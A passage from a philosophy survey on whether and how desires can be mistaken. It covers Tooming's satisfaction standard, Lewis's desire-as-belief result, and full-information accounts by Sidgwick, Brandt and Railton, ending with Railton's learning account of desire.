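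McCormack thinks this overestimates how sensitive desires are to evidence. People normally expect someone to give up a belief as soon as she has strong evidence against it, but it often seems unreasonable to expect her to drop a desire that quickly. The difference is a matter of degree, since people cling to some beliefs too. But if desires are beliefs about reasons, they should respond to evidence as well as other beliefs about reasons do. Gregory could say that a disposition to act makes these beliefs harder to give up. McCormack answers that he would then have to explain separately how people bring such dispositions under rational control, which his theory was supposed to explain.

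McCormack thinks that desires are appearances of value, so he has the opposite problem of explaining why the woman ever stops wanting the coffee. He could say that beliefs affect how things look. But Gregory objects that this influence may have nothing to do with reasons. If someone tells you that there are snakes about, nearby vines may look more like snakes, but the same may happen if you are told that there are none, because the mere mention of snakes puts you on edge. By contrast, a woman who loses interest in coffee because she has just brushed her teeth can give a reason, which is that the taste of mint would ruin it.

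In McCormack's solution, a desire depends on beliefs, perceptions and imaginings that describe the object without evaluating it, and the person has a capacity to feel what is valuable in the object as described. Evidence changes the description, which can change what the person feels. In his example from ordinary perception, Giulia and Valentina are in a eucalyptus forest where the saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones. Giulia sees two kinds of tree until Valentina explains, and then she sees the saplings as young versions of the big trees. The way the saplings look to her has changed to fit what she has learned, whereas the vines still look like snakes no matter what anyone says about snakes.

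McCormack can also explain stubborn desires. The woman may be so used to picturing coffee as delicious and reviving that she still does so when she believes the next cup will make her sick. Or she may picture the mint and the coffee correctly but fail to feel how nasty the combination would be. He suspects that the prospect of bodily pleasure triggers the capacity especially easily, which would explain why appetites are harder to change by reasoning than other desires.

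This explanation may be too flexible, because it can fit any outcome. If a desire changes, the evidence affected it, and if it does not, either the picture or the capacity failed. McCormack does not offer a way to tell which failed in a given case. But the distinction is useful because it separates two ways of being wrong. Ruth pictured the wrong afternoons, which is an error in the modest sense, widened to include imagination. A woman who pictures minty coffee accurately and still feels drawn to it is not mistaken about what it is like, so any error in her case would be in the desire itself.

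### Satisfaction as the standard

Tooming (2022), in *Desire's Own Reasons*, also looks for a standard that belongs to desire itself, but he starts from how desires change. He asks which considerations count for or against an intrinsic desire by the nature of desire, as evidence does for belief. If someone offered Ruth a thousand pounds to believe that the moon is hollow, she would have a reason of a sort to believe it, but she would find it very hard to do so for that reason. Tooming requires that considerations of the right kind affect desires directly, and that the person can see, at least roughly, why those considerations make the desire fitting.

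He first considers the standard that a desire is correct if it is fulfilled. This standard gives no guidance about what to want, though it seems natural. Under it, the reasons for a desire would be whatever explains why its object came about. The seller's accepting Ruth's cheque helps explain why she has a boat, so it is a reason to believe that she has one, but it is not a reason to want one.

Tooming next considers whether a desire is correct if the person has a second-order desire to have it. This faces the regress objection that Watson raised against Frankfurt, since the second-order desire needs a standard of correctness too. If some other feature of the second-order desire stops the regress, that feature is the real standard.

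Tooming then considers whether a desire is correct if its object is good. Many good things have nothing to do with Ruth, and she may agree that they are good without seeing why she in particular should want them. Tooming also doubts that ordinary people's desires reliably respond to what seems good in this impersonal sense, and thinks that anyone who says they do needs evidence. A more plausible view is that a desire is correct if its object is good for the person who has it. He does not reject this view but thinks it is too vague, because a thing can be good for someone by being useful to her, by helping her to flourish, or in several other ways, and her desires may not respond to all of them.

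Tooming defends the view that a desire is right about its object if getting the object would satisfy the person. Someone who wants ice cream fulfils her desire by eating it, but if the ice cream disappoints her, Tooming thinks something was wrong with the desire. He does not define satisfaction, but he denies that it is the same as pleasure. Someone may feel only relief and still be satisfied, while direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres might be pleasant without satisfying her. He compares satisfaction to feeling satisfied with one's life, except that it concerns one particular thing. On this account, the dill in a mushroom soup is a reason to want the soup if it helps to explain why eating the soup would be satisfying.

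Tooming thinks this standard meets his requirements because satisfaction tends to strengthen desires and disappointment tends to weaken them. People can also anticipate satisfaction or disappointment by imagining that they have what they want. This matters for desires that they can fulfil only once, such as climbing Everest for the first time. He cites experiments in which Gaesser and colleagues found that people were more willing to help someone after vividly imagining themselves doing so. In other experiments he cites, imagining food in an appealing way strengthened cravings for it. These findings support his claim that imagined satisfaction affects how much people want things. They do not show that desires ought to meet this standard, and Tooming does not try to answer philosophers who doubt that one can derive norms from the nature of a mental state.

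One objection is that satisfaction is only the fulfilment of further desires. Perhaps a disappointed eater wanted the ice cream to be delicious, and Ruth wanted not to be sick. Tooming replies that if failing to get something else explains the disappointment, the original desire was probably instrumental. This seems wrong about Ruth, who wanted to sail for its own sake and also wanted not to be sick. His better reply is that satisfaction would still be an informative standard, because even if it consists in the fulfilment of certain important desires, one can use those to judge the rest.

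By Tooming's standard, Ruth's desire to sail was incorrect, at least if her first season was typical. The standard also implies that a man who would be deeply satisfied by hurting his neighbour has a correct desire to hurt him. Tooming accepts this unwelcome result, and thinks such a desire can meet desire's own standard while the man still ought not, all things considered, to have it.

### Desires beyond one's own experience

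The standard fits desires for ice cream and boats fairly well, because the person will be there to find out whether getting them satisfies her. It is harder to apply to desires about what happens after she dies. Suppose Ruth wants people to flourish two hundred years from now. Tooming says her desire can be correct because she would be satisfied if she were alive then and knew about it. But she could also want her friends to remember her after her death, and that desire would not be fulfilled if she were alive to enjoy it. Tooming considers asking whether her ghost would be satisfied, but he finds it hard to believe there are facts about what satisfies ghosts.

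Desires for other people's good can raise the same problem while the person who has them is alive. Tooming imagines wanting a friend to do something that will please the friend but would cause Tooming great discomfort if he knew of it. He therefore wants it to happen without his knowledge, but he cannot be satisfied by something he is unaware of. He speculates that another person's satisfaction can sometimes be the standard for whether a desire is correct. That person must be so close that one's own desires have come to respond to her smiles and frowns, as with a spouse or a child. If anyone's satisfaction counted, everyone would have a reason to want whatever would satisfy anybody. Ruth's desire that her friends remember her could then be correct after all, if remembering her would satisfy them and they were close enough to her.

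These two extensions still do not cover every case. Suppose Ruth reads that a thief has taken a stranger's savings, and wants somebody to replace the money without her hearing about it. She cannot be satisfied that this has happened, because part of what she wants is not to know. The stranger would be satisfied, but he is not close to her. On Tooming's account, nothing about desire itself counts in favour of what she wants, although it seems a good thing to want. Tooming could say that she has moral reasons to want it. But when people want someone else to be well, the natural test of whether they are right is how that person fares, and satisfaction seems to be at most a sign of that.

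### Lewis's result

This is a reason to return to goodness, but one way of doing so faces a formal obstacle. David Lewis argued in papers of 1988 and 1996 that a rational person who learns from evidence in the ordinary way cannot always want something exactly to the extent that she believes it to be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) sets out his argument and a way round it.

Let A be a proposition, such as that Ruth will sail in the club race in June. Write D(A) for how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P for her degrees of belief. The thesis is then

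D(A) = P(A is good).

In the decision theory that Lewis used, how much a person wants A is an average. She considers the different ways in which A could be true and weights the value of each by how likely it is, given A. Suppose Ruth now learns that she will sail in the race. The average already covered only the cases in which she sails, so D(A) stays the same. But her degree of belief that A is good is now whatever it was before on the supposition that A is true. If the thesis still holds after she has learned this, then

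D(A) = P(A is good, given A).

Both equations have D(A) on the left, so the two probabilities on the right must be equal. This means that whether A is true must make no difference to how likely A is to be good, for every rational person and whatever she has learned.

Counterexamples are easy to find. The club is drawing lots for the last place in the race. Ruth assigns a probability of 1/2 to getting the place and 1/2 to sailing in the race being good, and she regards the two questions as independent. A friend who knows both answers tells her truthfully, "Either you're in it or you're missing something good." Ruth learns only that at least one of the two propositions is true, which rules out one of four equally likely possibilities and leaves the other three equally likely.

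| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She sails, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She sails, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not sail, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She does not sail, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that sailing in the race is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But sailing is still good in half the cases in which she sails, so the probability that it is good given that she sails remains 1/2. The thesis now requires D(A) to be both 2/3 and 1/2. Hájek and Pettit add that it does not help to say that desire only roughly matches belief, since other examples make the gap much wider.

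The argument assumes that the average is the right measure of desire, that Ruth should revise her beliefs by ruling out possibilities in this way, and that the thesis still applies to her afterwards. It also assumes that "A is good" is the same proposition before and after she hears from her friend. Hájek and Pettit question this last assumption. If what counts as good depends partly on the judge's state of mind, the proposition may change as Ruth's beliefs do, and the two sides of the equation may stay equal. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because nothing suggests that a proposition that changes in this way is about objective goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that one can disagree with Hume about whether beliefs require desires without believing in objective goodness. That is fair, but if the standard for goodness changes whenever Ruth changes her mind, it is less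 clear that her desires could fail to meet it.

Others have questioned the rest of the argument. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest that one could adopt causal decision theory, which weighs an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. They also suggest that the result might apply only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory might be unable to express what Hume's opponents mean. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that Lewis's own principles show that one of his essential assumptions is false. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson object to the step in which D(A) stays the same when Ruth learns that A is true, arguing that it is inconsistent with the standard version of the theory that Lewis was using. One can also doubt this step because people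 often stop wanting something once they know they have it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result does not apply to Stampe and Oddie, because they do not think that desires are beliefs. It may not apply to Gregory either, because how confident a person is that she has a reason differs from how strong she takes that reason to be. She can be certain that she has a very slight reason to do something, and nobody would expect her to want to do it as much as she possibly could.

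Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that allows for this difference. He said that a rational person wants a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is how good it might be, averaged over the possibilities. The race is consistent with this thesis if one calculates the average assuming that the thing happens. If sailing in the race counts as 1 when it is good and 0 when it is not, its expected goodness is 1/2 both before and after Ruth hears from her friend, because she learns nothing from the news about how good the race will be if she is in it.

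Broome thought that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this thesis, so it does not settle their dispute. It also measures a desire against the person's expectations, which may be mistaken. Ruth expected a great deal of her boat, so by Broome's measure she was right to want it as much as she did.

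## What would a person want with full information?

Broome's measure uses Ruth's expectations as they stand. One could instead ask how much she would have wanted a boat if she had known beforehand what owning one would be like. On full-information accounts, what is good for a person, or rational for her to want, is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and vividly grasped them.

These accounts appeal to philosophers who think a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her but recognize that her actual attitudes are often badly informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. People can also fail to want things they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted.

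### Sidgwick's definition

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), started from a view he traced to Thomas Hobbes, that a man calls good whatever he desires. But people want some things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. Sidgwick explained that they foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance, so foreseeing them weakens the desire too little. A thing may also turn out less good than it seemed, even apart from its effects. He concluded that what people desire is only the apparent good.

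He therefore turned to what is desirable, meaning what a person would desire if they thought they could get it by their own action and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He included the first condition because prudent people suppress desires for things they can't control, such as fine weather, without thinking those things any less good.

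Sidgwick defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined what they would be like. He relied on desires at the moment of choice, rather than a lack of later regret, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may lose any wish for a better life and die contented.

This definition refers only to what someone would want in certain circumstances, so it contains no value judgement. Sidgwick found it intelligible and admissible, but he preferred to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, because he thought the calm desire for one's own good has an authority that other desires lack. Brandt, an American philosopher writing a century later, tried to give an account that relied only on facts and logic.

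### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives all possible criticism based on facts and logic. He is mainly interested in intrinsic desires. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, suggests that intrinsic desires would resist such criticism most, whereas facts clearly affect instrumental desires.

Brandt's test is a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would not survive. Despite the name, this is not a treatment that therapists offer. Brandt looked at several kinds of therapy and kept only the parts in which patients confront facts and logic.

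The information must be available. Brandt counts information as available if the science of the person's day accepts it or publicly accessible evidence supports it, including what other people report about themselves. Ruth's desire for a boat had to survive what any sailor could have told her, but not discoveries that nobody had made yet. Information is relevant if having it in mind would affect the desire. This test is causal, so a fact can be relevant even if Ruth does not judge that it counts against sailing.

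The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, notes that Brandt also distinguishes objective from subjective rationality. An objectively rational desire reflects all the available, relevant information, while a subjectively rational one reflects whatever the person's own evidence supports. Ruth's desire probably failed both tests, since she knew about the ferries.

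Brandt requires vividness for much the same reason that Sidgwick spoke of feeling effects in advance. A drinker may sincerely agree that he will have a headache tomorrow and still pour another glass. To represent the headache in an ideally vivid way, he must attend to it fully and in detail, with no doubt that it will come. He must do this repeatedly because Brandt thinks people learn many desires gradually, by association, and have to unlearn them gradually too. Timing also matters, since the thought of a headache is likely to have more effect on his desire to drink when he is about to pour a glass than at breakfast.

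Brandt describes the process as value-free reflection. It excludes evaluative language, the prestige of other people, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. If a therapist whom Ruth admired told her that sailing was a selfish hobby, and she lost interest, the cause might be the therapist's standing or values rather than any fact about boats. Sennett objects to separating the facts from the rest of the therapy in this way. Evidence that a whole course of therapy changes people's desires is not evidence that the facts would change them without the therapist.

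### How a desire fades

Brandt draws his account of this process from the psychology of learning. People come to like a neutral thing when it repeatedly accompanies something pleasant, and the liking spreads to things that resemble it. Piper describes how they can unlearn it. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops coming, and the liking eventually fades. In discrimination, which matters most to Brandt, the person reminds herself how the present object differs from the things it resembles.

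Brandt names four kinds of mistaken desire that would tend to fade in this way:

- Some desires depend on false beliefs. A student might want to be a surgeon because she wrongly thinks her parents have set their hearts on it.
- Some are artificial, in that people pick them up from the attitudes of those around them and could not have acquired them from experience of the thing itself. A boy might learn to despise plumbing in a family that has never met a plumber.
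- Some generalise from untypical examples, as when one bad-tempered dog leaves a child with a dislike of all dogs.
- Some are exaggerated because of early deprivation. A man who grew up poor might want savings far beyond anything he could need.

A person might unlearn an aversion that generalises from untypical examples. Suppose, to take Piper's example, that a boy's parents scold him whenever he plays. Playing begins to make him uneasy, and the unease spreads to jokes and holidays, until at forty he cannot enjoy a game of cards. His aversion generalises from one household, where play led to punishment, to everywhere else. In cognitive psychotherapy, he would remind himself each time someone got out the cards that his parents were not there, that his friends played every Friday, and that nobody had ever punished them for it. He already believes all this, but if he pictured it clearly and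 often enough, he might gradually stop associating the game with scolding, and the unease would fade.

Brandt would have to call the aversion rational if it never faded. He accepted this consequence, writing that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing will extinguish them and that "by my definition these qualify as rational". Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. A compulsive eater may be fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic may go on drinking after he has lost his job and his family. By Brandt's definition, their desires would be rational because the facts have no effect on them.

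Sennett suggests that one could instead call a desire rational only if exposure to the facts would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if exposure would have no effect. The alcoholic's desire would then be non-rational, which sounds better. But the facts may also have no effect on someone's liking for walnuts, which would then be non-rational too. There seems to be nothing wrong with walnuts, so this is awkward for Brandt, who wants to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

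### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the informed person a different role. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who is homesick and has an upset stomach. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. But Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Clear fluids would soon make him feel better, though he would find them distasteful.

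Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Brandt, by contrast, requires only the available information. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, or at least to seek, if he were in Lonnie's situation, and the answer is to drink clear fluids. Railton concludes that a person's good is, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". Philosophers often call the informed self an ideal adviser.

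Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because full information changes what a person needs. Lonnie-Plus presumably does not want more information, since he already has it all, but more information might be very good for Lonnie. Similarly, a fully informed Ruth would have no use for a week's crewing in April, which was just what the real Ruth needed. The adviser's answer is a second-order desire, like those in Frankfurt's account, but it belongs to an imaginary, informed self and concerns what the actual person wants.

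Railton admits that the adviser may not be able to set his own desires aside completely when he imagines being in Lonnie's place. He compares this to the problem of measuring people's preferences, where even asking people about their preferences or getting them to reflect can change the preferences they express.

Railton thinks fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks he can get, not because Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink them. Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them because of those same facts. Railton compares a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and judges that a certain rate of decay has a probability of one in five. She gives that answer because the probability is one in five, and her answer does not make it so.

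This view is easiest to accept about things that are good as a means. Facts about digestion explain why water would help Lonnie feel well, but it is less obvious which further facts make feeling well good for him. Railton says that something is intrinsically good for a person if it is in her objective interest without reference to any of her other interests. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) focuses on intrinsic interests and argues that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals.

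### How wants move towards interests

Nobody can consult a fully informed self, but Railton thinks that people's wants can move towards their interests anyway. As his story continues, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up, which is also familiar, and drinks two lukewarm bottles. He drinks more that night and feels much better in the morning, but he still doesn't know that he was dehydrated. The next time he falls ill abroad, he may look for 7-Up or something like it. After several such trips, he may come to want clear drinks and dislike the thought of milk whenever he feels that way.

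Railton describes a wants/interests mechanism through which people tend to keep wants that they can satisfy and that lead to satisfactory results, and to lose others. They may not notice these changes, or may be mistaken about why they happen. In Brandt's process, by contrast, the person has to have the facts in mind. In Railton's later account of desire, experience corrects an expectation that is part of the desire itself.

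The mechanism can apply to more than bodily needs. Railton describes an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician but takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. Railton also derives predictions, including that people should usually judge their own interests better than others can, and that they should agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. He does not claim to know that these predictions are correct, only that they fit widely held views.

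Railton's main argument for the mechanism is evolutionary. Humans rely on wants more than on instincts, and they have lived in many different environments. They probably would not have survived if their wants had been unable to adjust at least roughly to their essential needs. Railton claims no more precision for this argument than for the argument that human eyes must be able to detect objects the size of a predator. People now live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved, so what they are driven to seek may not be what would please them most.

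He also thinks it quite common for people to go through life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. They may never have the experience that would correct them, or not have it often enough. Culture lets people learn from other people's lives, but it can also teach them to want things that are against their interests. Lonnie learned quickly because each bottle made him feel better within hours. If the milk had harmed him only after twenty years, he would have gone on enjoying it.

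### Rational desire, a person's good and value

Brandt and Railton both appeal to what an informed person would want, but Brandt uses it to define rational desire, while Railton uses it to define what is good for someone. Lonnie's desire for milk may be reasonable given what he knows, even though milk is bad for him. Railton has a separate, narrower notion of rationality, on which acting rationally means pursuing one's ends effectively.

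A person's good also differs from moral goodness. Railton grants that some people might, because of their makeup, have an objective interest in something cruel. He would rather call such a thing morally bad than insist that it could not be good for them, which he considers wishful thinking.

Value is a third thing. Lewis (1989) discusses dispositional theories, which define value by the attitudes people would be disposed to take under suitable conditions. Ruth wants people to flourish two hundred years from now. She may still want this after learning every fact she could, and their flourishing may be valuable, even if it does her no good. So a successful objection to a full-information account of one of these three things may not defeat such accounts of the other two.

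### Conditioning or reasoning?

Piper thinks Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning. If the man who dislikes cards reasoned about his aversion, he would see that it rests on a bad generalisation and reject it for that reason. In cognitive psychotherapy, he instead repeats some thoughts until the aversion wears off. Piper concludes that Brandt has found a way to distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. Gregory drew a similar contrast with his example of the vines that look like snakes.

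Brandt's best defence is that his process, unlike ordinary conditioning, allows only truths that the evidence supports. An advertiser can wear down an aversion with false promises and a famous face. Brandt could add that if Hume was right, no inference can remove an intrinsic desire by itself, so it is unfair to criticise his process for not being an inference. This defence shows that his process changes desires using better information than advertising does, but not that the changes are fitting responses to the facts. As Sennett points out, Brandt considers only how a person would respond to the information, not how she should respond.

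A related difficulty is that almost any learned desire might count as irrational. A woman who likes Christmas carols probably learned to like them because they came with presents and a warm house. She could remind herself that the carol playing in the supermarket comes with neither. Brandt saw the problem and mentioned carols and affection for one's mother as examples. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually weaken it, not just because we can imagine them weakening it.

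Piper replies that this distinction is empty, because we can still only conceive of what would actually happen in an imagined situation. This seems wrong, since one can conceive of a pebble dissolving in tea even though it would not dissolve. Piper makes a stronger objection when she says that Brandt needs to know in advance that benevolent desires would survive cognitive psychotherapy, but would have to wait and see which desires did. She argues that his defence of his moral theory relies on benevolence that people have independently of cognitive psychotherapy, although he credits the therapy.

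### Vivid facts

A desire can also fade when nothing seems to have been wrong with it. Allan Gibbard raised this objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Suppose a woman enjoys having dinner with friends. If she pictured their digestion accurately and in detail at every meal, she might lose all desire to eat in company. By Brandt's definition her desire would then be irrational, even though she had made no mistake about dinner. Vivid facts can also strengthen a desire that a person is better off resisting. For example, an official may stay honest partly because she never lets herself picture what a bribe would buy.

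Brandt could accept these results because he was proposing a new meaning for "rational", not describing how people already use the word. But people ask whether a desire is irrational partly to decide whether to give it up, and it would be silly to give up dinner with friends on these grounds.

Railton's version handles this case better. The woman's informed self may be unable to face a meal, but she has to say what she would want the actual woman to want, and the actual woman is not thinking about anyone's stomach. The informed self would presumably tell her to go and enjoy herself. For this to work, the informed self must keep her own disgust out of her advice, which is the difficulty Railton acknowledged. This reply also answers Gibbard's objection only as it applies to the woman's good, not as it applies to Brandt's account of rational desire.

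Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, found a further problem with vividness, since a person can represent the same fact vividly in many ways. Suppose Ruth considers the fact that she will be sick on most of her trips. She might picture the bucket and the smell of diesel, or she might picture telling the story afterwards in the pub to people who have all been sick themselves. Both pictures could be accurate and detailed, but repeating the first a hundred times might cure her of wanting a boat, while repeating the second as often might leave her as keen as ever. Even if Ruth had to use both, their order and the time she gave each could affect the outcome.

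The most promising answer is to call a desire irrational only if it would fade however the person pictured the facts, and to accept that some desires are neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational. Railton readily accepts a similar result, since he allows that an adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case a person would have more than one best option. He also gives two reasons to expect fairly definite answers. People can often say how someone's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and a long series of such steps might lead to full information. People whose beliefs become more alike also tend to become more alike in what they want. He calls the assumption that the order of the steps makes no difference "a big 'if'", and whether different routes of reflection lead to different desires is partly an empirical question. The answer seems much more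 definite for Lonnie than for someone choosing a career, because it is hard to think of an accurate way to picture dehydration that would leave him wanting milk.

### Knowing what other lives are like

One mind may also be unable to hold all the information needed to choose between whole ways of life. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, groups Sidgwick, John Rawls, Brandt and Railton as proposing ideal advisers. She traces the appeal of such views to the thought that people could evaluate their options if they had enough information about all of them at once.

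Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. To compare lives, the adviser has to know what each would be like for the person living it. Descriptions may not be enough, so it seems she needs first-hand experience. But some experiences depend on not having had others. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who does not know what other ways of life are open to her. An adviser who remembered being a surgeon in Chicago could not know at first hand what it is like to be that woman, because the adviser would already know about another way of life.

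Sobel doubts that an adviser's judgement would be worth trusting if she lived each life in turn, forgot it before she began the next, and recovered all the memories at the end. She would suddenly remember having cared deeply about things that her other lives had taught her to find ridiculous. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limits the account removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

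Railton has some room to reply because his account does not need the adviser to exist. On his view, facts about a person and her circumstances make something good for her. He hoped that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would eventually let philosophers drop "any essential reference" to the imaginary adviser. Most desires can also be assessed without surveying possible lives. Lonnie-Plus only has to know about milk, water and one unhappy traveller, and Ruth could have learned most of what mattered in a week. Sobel's argument seriously weakens the idea of a complete ranking of everything a person could do with her life. Without the theory Railton hoped for, it is hard to say what would make such a ranking correct.

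### Why listen to the informed self?

Even if the adviser could know everything, it is unclear why the actual person should care what she thinks. Rosati argues that what people can appreciate depends on their personalities, and that gaining full information might change a personality a great deal. A Ruth who knew exactly what it was like to be a nun, a gambler and a champion rower might not share the concerns of the accountant who bought a boat. Her advice would come from a point of view that the real Ruth does not have and might not admire. Sobel adds that the adviser might see her uninformed self the way people now see the prospect of severe brain damage, and prefer that her uninformed self were dead.

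Murphy compares doubts of this kind to a familiar doubt about Rawls's theory of justice. In that theory, imaginary people choose principles without knowing who they will be, and critics asked why their choice should bind real people. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says that desire-based accounts of the good are attractive because they do not judge a life by goals completely alien to the person living it. An account loses that attraction if the adviser is a stranger to that person.

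Railton looks for the adviser's authority in the worries people already have. Someone who wonders whether she really ought to want a thing usually suspects that she knows too little about it, or that a few striking features have captivated her. If she learned that her fully informed self would still want her to want it, she would worry less, and if she learned the opposite, she would worry more. Railton grants that logic may not require this response, which may be "merely psychological". But it is her own response, so the adviser's opinion is not alien to her.

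That seems right when the amount of information is modest. If Ruth had spent a week crewing and come home no longer wanting a boat, she would easily have recognised herself in the person who had changed her mind. This helps less the more the adviser knows, because Ruth only suspects that she has overlooked something about boats, and that does not commit her to trusting a woman who has been a nun.

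Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser cannot want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The information she could reliably convey therefore limits what she can reasonably recommend. This limit ties her advice to what the actual person could rationally want. It suits an account of rational desire fairly well, but an account of a person's good much less well, because clear fluids would help Lonnie even if nobody could persuade him of it.

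## How does experience correct a desire?

In an example Railton gave in 1986, Lonnie falls ill abroad and starts looking for clear drinks, although no one advises him to and he never learns that he is dehydrated. Railton attributed this to a general tendency for people to keep the wants that turn out well. He later traced the tendency to the nature of desire. On his learning account, a desire includes an expectation about its object, and it grows or weakens depending on whether experience matches that expectation. Railton presented the account in *That Obscure Object, Desire*, a 2012 address to the American Philosophical Association, and set it out more fully in *Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire*, his chapter in a 2017 book edited by Lauria and Deonna.

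His main example in the chapter is a law graduate who gets her dream job at a leading New York firm. She works hard and becomes a partner well ahead of schedule, then finds that this isn't the life she wants. She would say she has learned this. But people can learn only what is true. Nobody can learn from a text message that a friend is back in town if the friend is still away. If she has really learned something, there must be a fact she now grasps.

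Hume's followers would say that she has learned a fact about means. She wanted a satisfying life, believed that a partnership would give her one, and found out that it doesn't. Her desire for a satisfying life hasn't changed, and only her beliefs have improved. Railton agrees that her beliefs changed, but he thinks experience also corrected her desire to be a partner.

### Favour, expectation and correction

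By Railton's definition, someone who desires a thing favours it, meaning she has some degree of positive feeling towards a representation of it, such as an image of herself as a partner. This favour produces an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial, and a matching degree of motivation to bring it about. The favour then tends to strengthen or weaken depending on whether later experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

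Suppose that at twenty-six the lawyer imagines being a partner, with clients who ask for her by name. The idea attracts her strongly, so she expects a great deal from that life and stays at her desk until eleven. Once she is a partner, she spends most of her time checking other people's hours and taking clients to dinner. Month after month, she finds the life less satisfying than she expected. The thought of being a partner gradually loses its attraction, and her expectation and effort fall too, because the attraction was sustaining them. This can happen without her drawing any conclusion. Railton grants that people can find it difficult to tell what has disappointed them, and she might, for example, blame her commute.

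Aversions change in the same way. Someone who dreads a party expects to have a bad time, and if she enjoys it she is surprised but not disappointed. After enough such surprises, her dread will lessen, and she may even start to look forward to parties.

In the 2012 address, Railton discussed Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios. According to *Railton, Peter* (2013), a reader's summary of the address, Railton seemed to agree with Quinn that the man has no desire. A desire combines an attraction with a striving, and the man has only the striving, which is also why experience never corrects him.

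Railton argues that even hunger involves an expectation, drawing on the work of the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. On an older theory in psychology, a lack of food creates a drive to eat, and food is rewarding because it reduces the drive, so an animal could be hungry without representing eating at all. Berridge concluded that reducing a drive is not one of the main ways in which rewards work. When experimenters kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, the dogs still wanted to eat as soon as food appeared. They had no shortage of food to make up, so they seem to have favoured eating itself.

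### The parallel with belief

Railton thinks belief has the same structure. To believe something is to have some degree of confidence in a representation. This confidence leads us to expect that things are or will be as represented, and it strengthens when experience confirms the expectation and weakens when experience contradicts it.

Railton takes this view of belief from Hume, who noticed that people can imagine a thing at will but can't believe it at will. If believing a thing meant adding another idea to the thought of it, such as the idea of reality, people could believe whatever they pleased, because they can combine ideas freely. Hume concluded that belief is a feeling towards an idea. Railton makes the same argument about desire. Ruth can add the idea of goodness to the thought of washing the car and still not want to wash it.

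Railton uses the parallel to answer the objection that experience can't correct a desire because a desire can't be true or false. He describes a watch that keeps good time at home but is erratic in the tropics. In the tropics he relies on it less, and he looks for another clock before an important appointment. Unlike the claim that it is twelve o'clock, his degree of confidence in that claim is neither true nor false, but it can be higher or lower than the evidence supports. Railton holds that a degree of favour can similarly be too high or too low.

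He also uses the structure to explain how a desire can have both directions of fit, in different parts. The favourable picture of the object should match the world, as the detective's list should, while the world should match the motivation, as it should match the shopper's list. Lauria argues in his own chapter of the book that desires do not have both directions.

Railton also finds examples of mistaken favour in Hume. Hume observed that people prefer what is close at hand to something more distant, even when they are "fully convinc'd" that the distant thing is better. Their belief is right, so the error must lie in the strength of their desire. Hume thought sympathy with other people could partly correct this error, and Railton adds sympathy with one's future self. These passages are hard to reconcile with Hume's claim that only a judgement can strictly be unreasonable, but they describe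 a familiar kind of mistake that is not about means.

### A rule for correcting an estimate

A single line of arithmetic shows how disappointment could correct an expectation a little at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (experience − old estimate).

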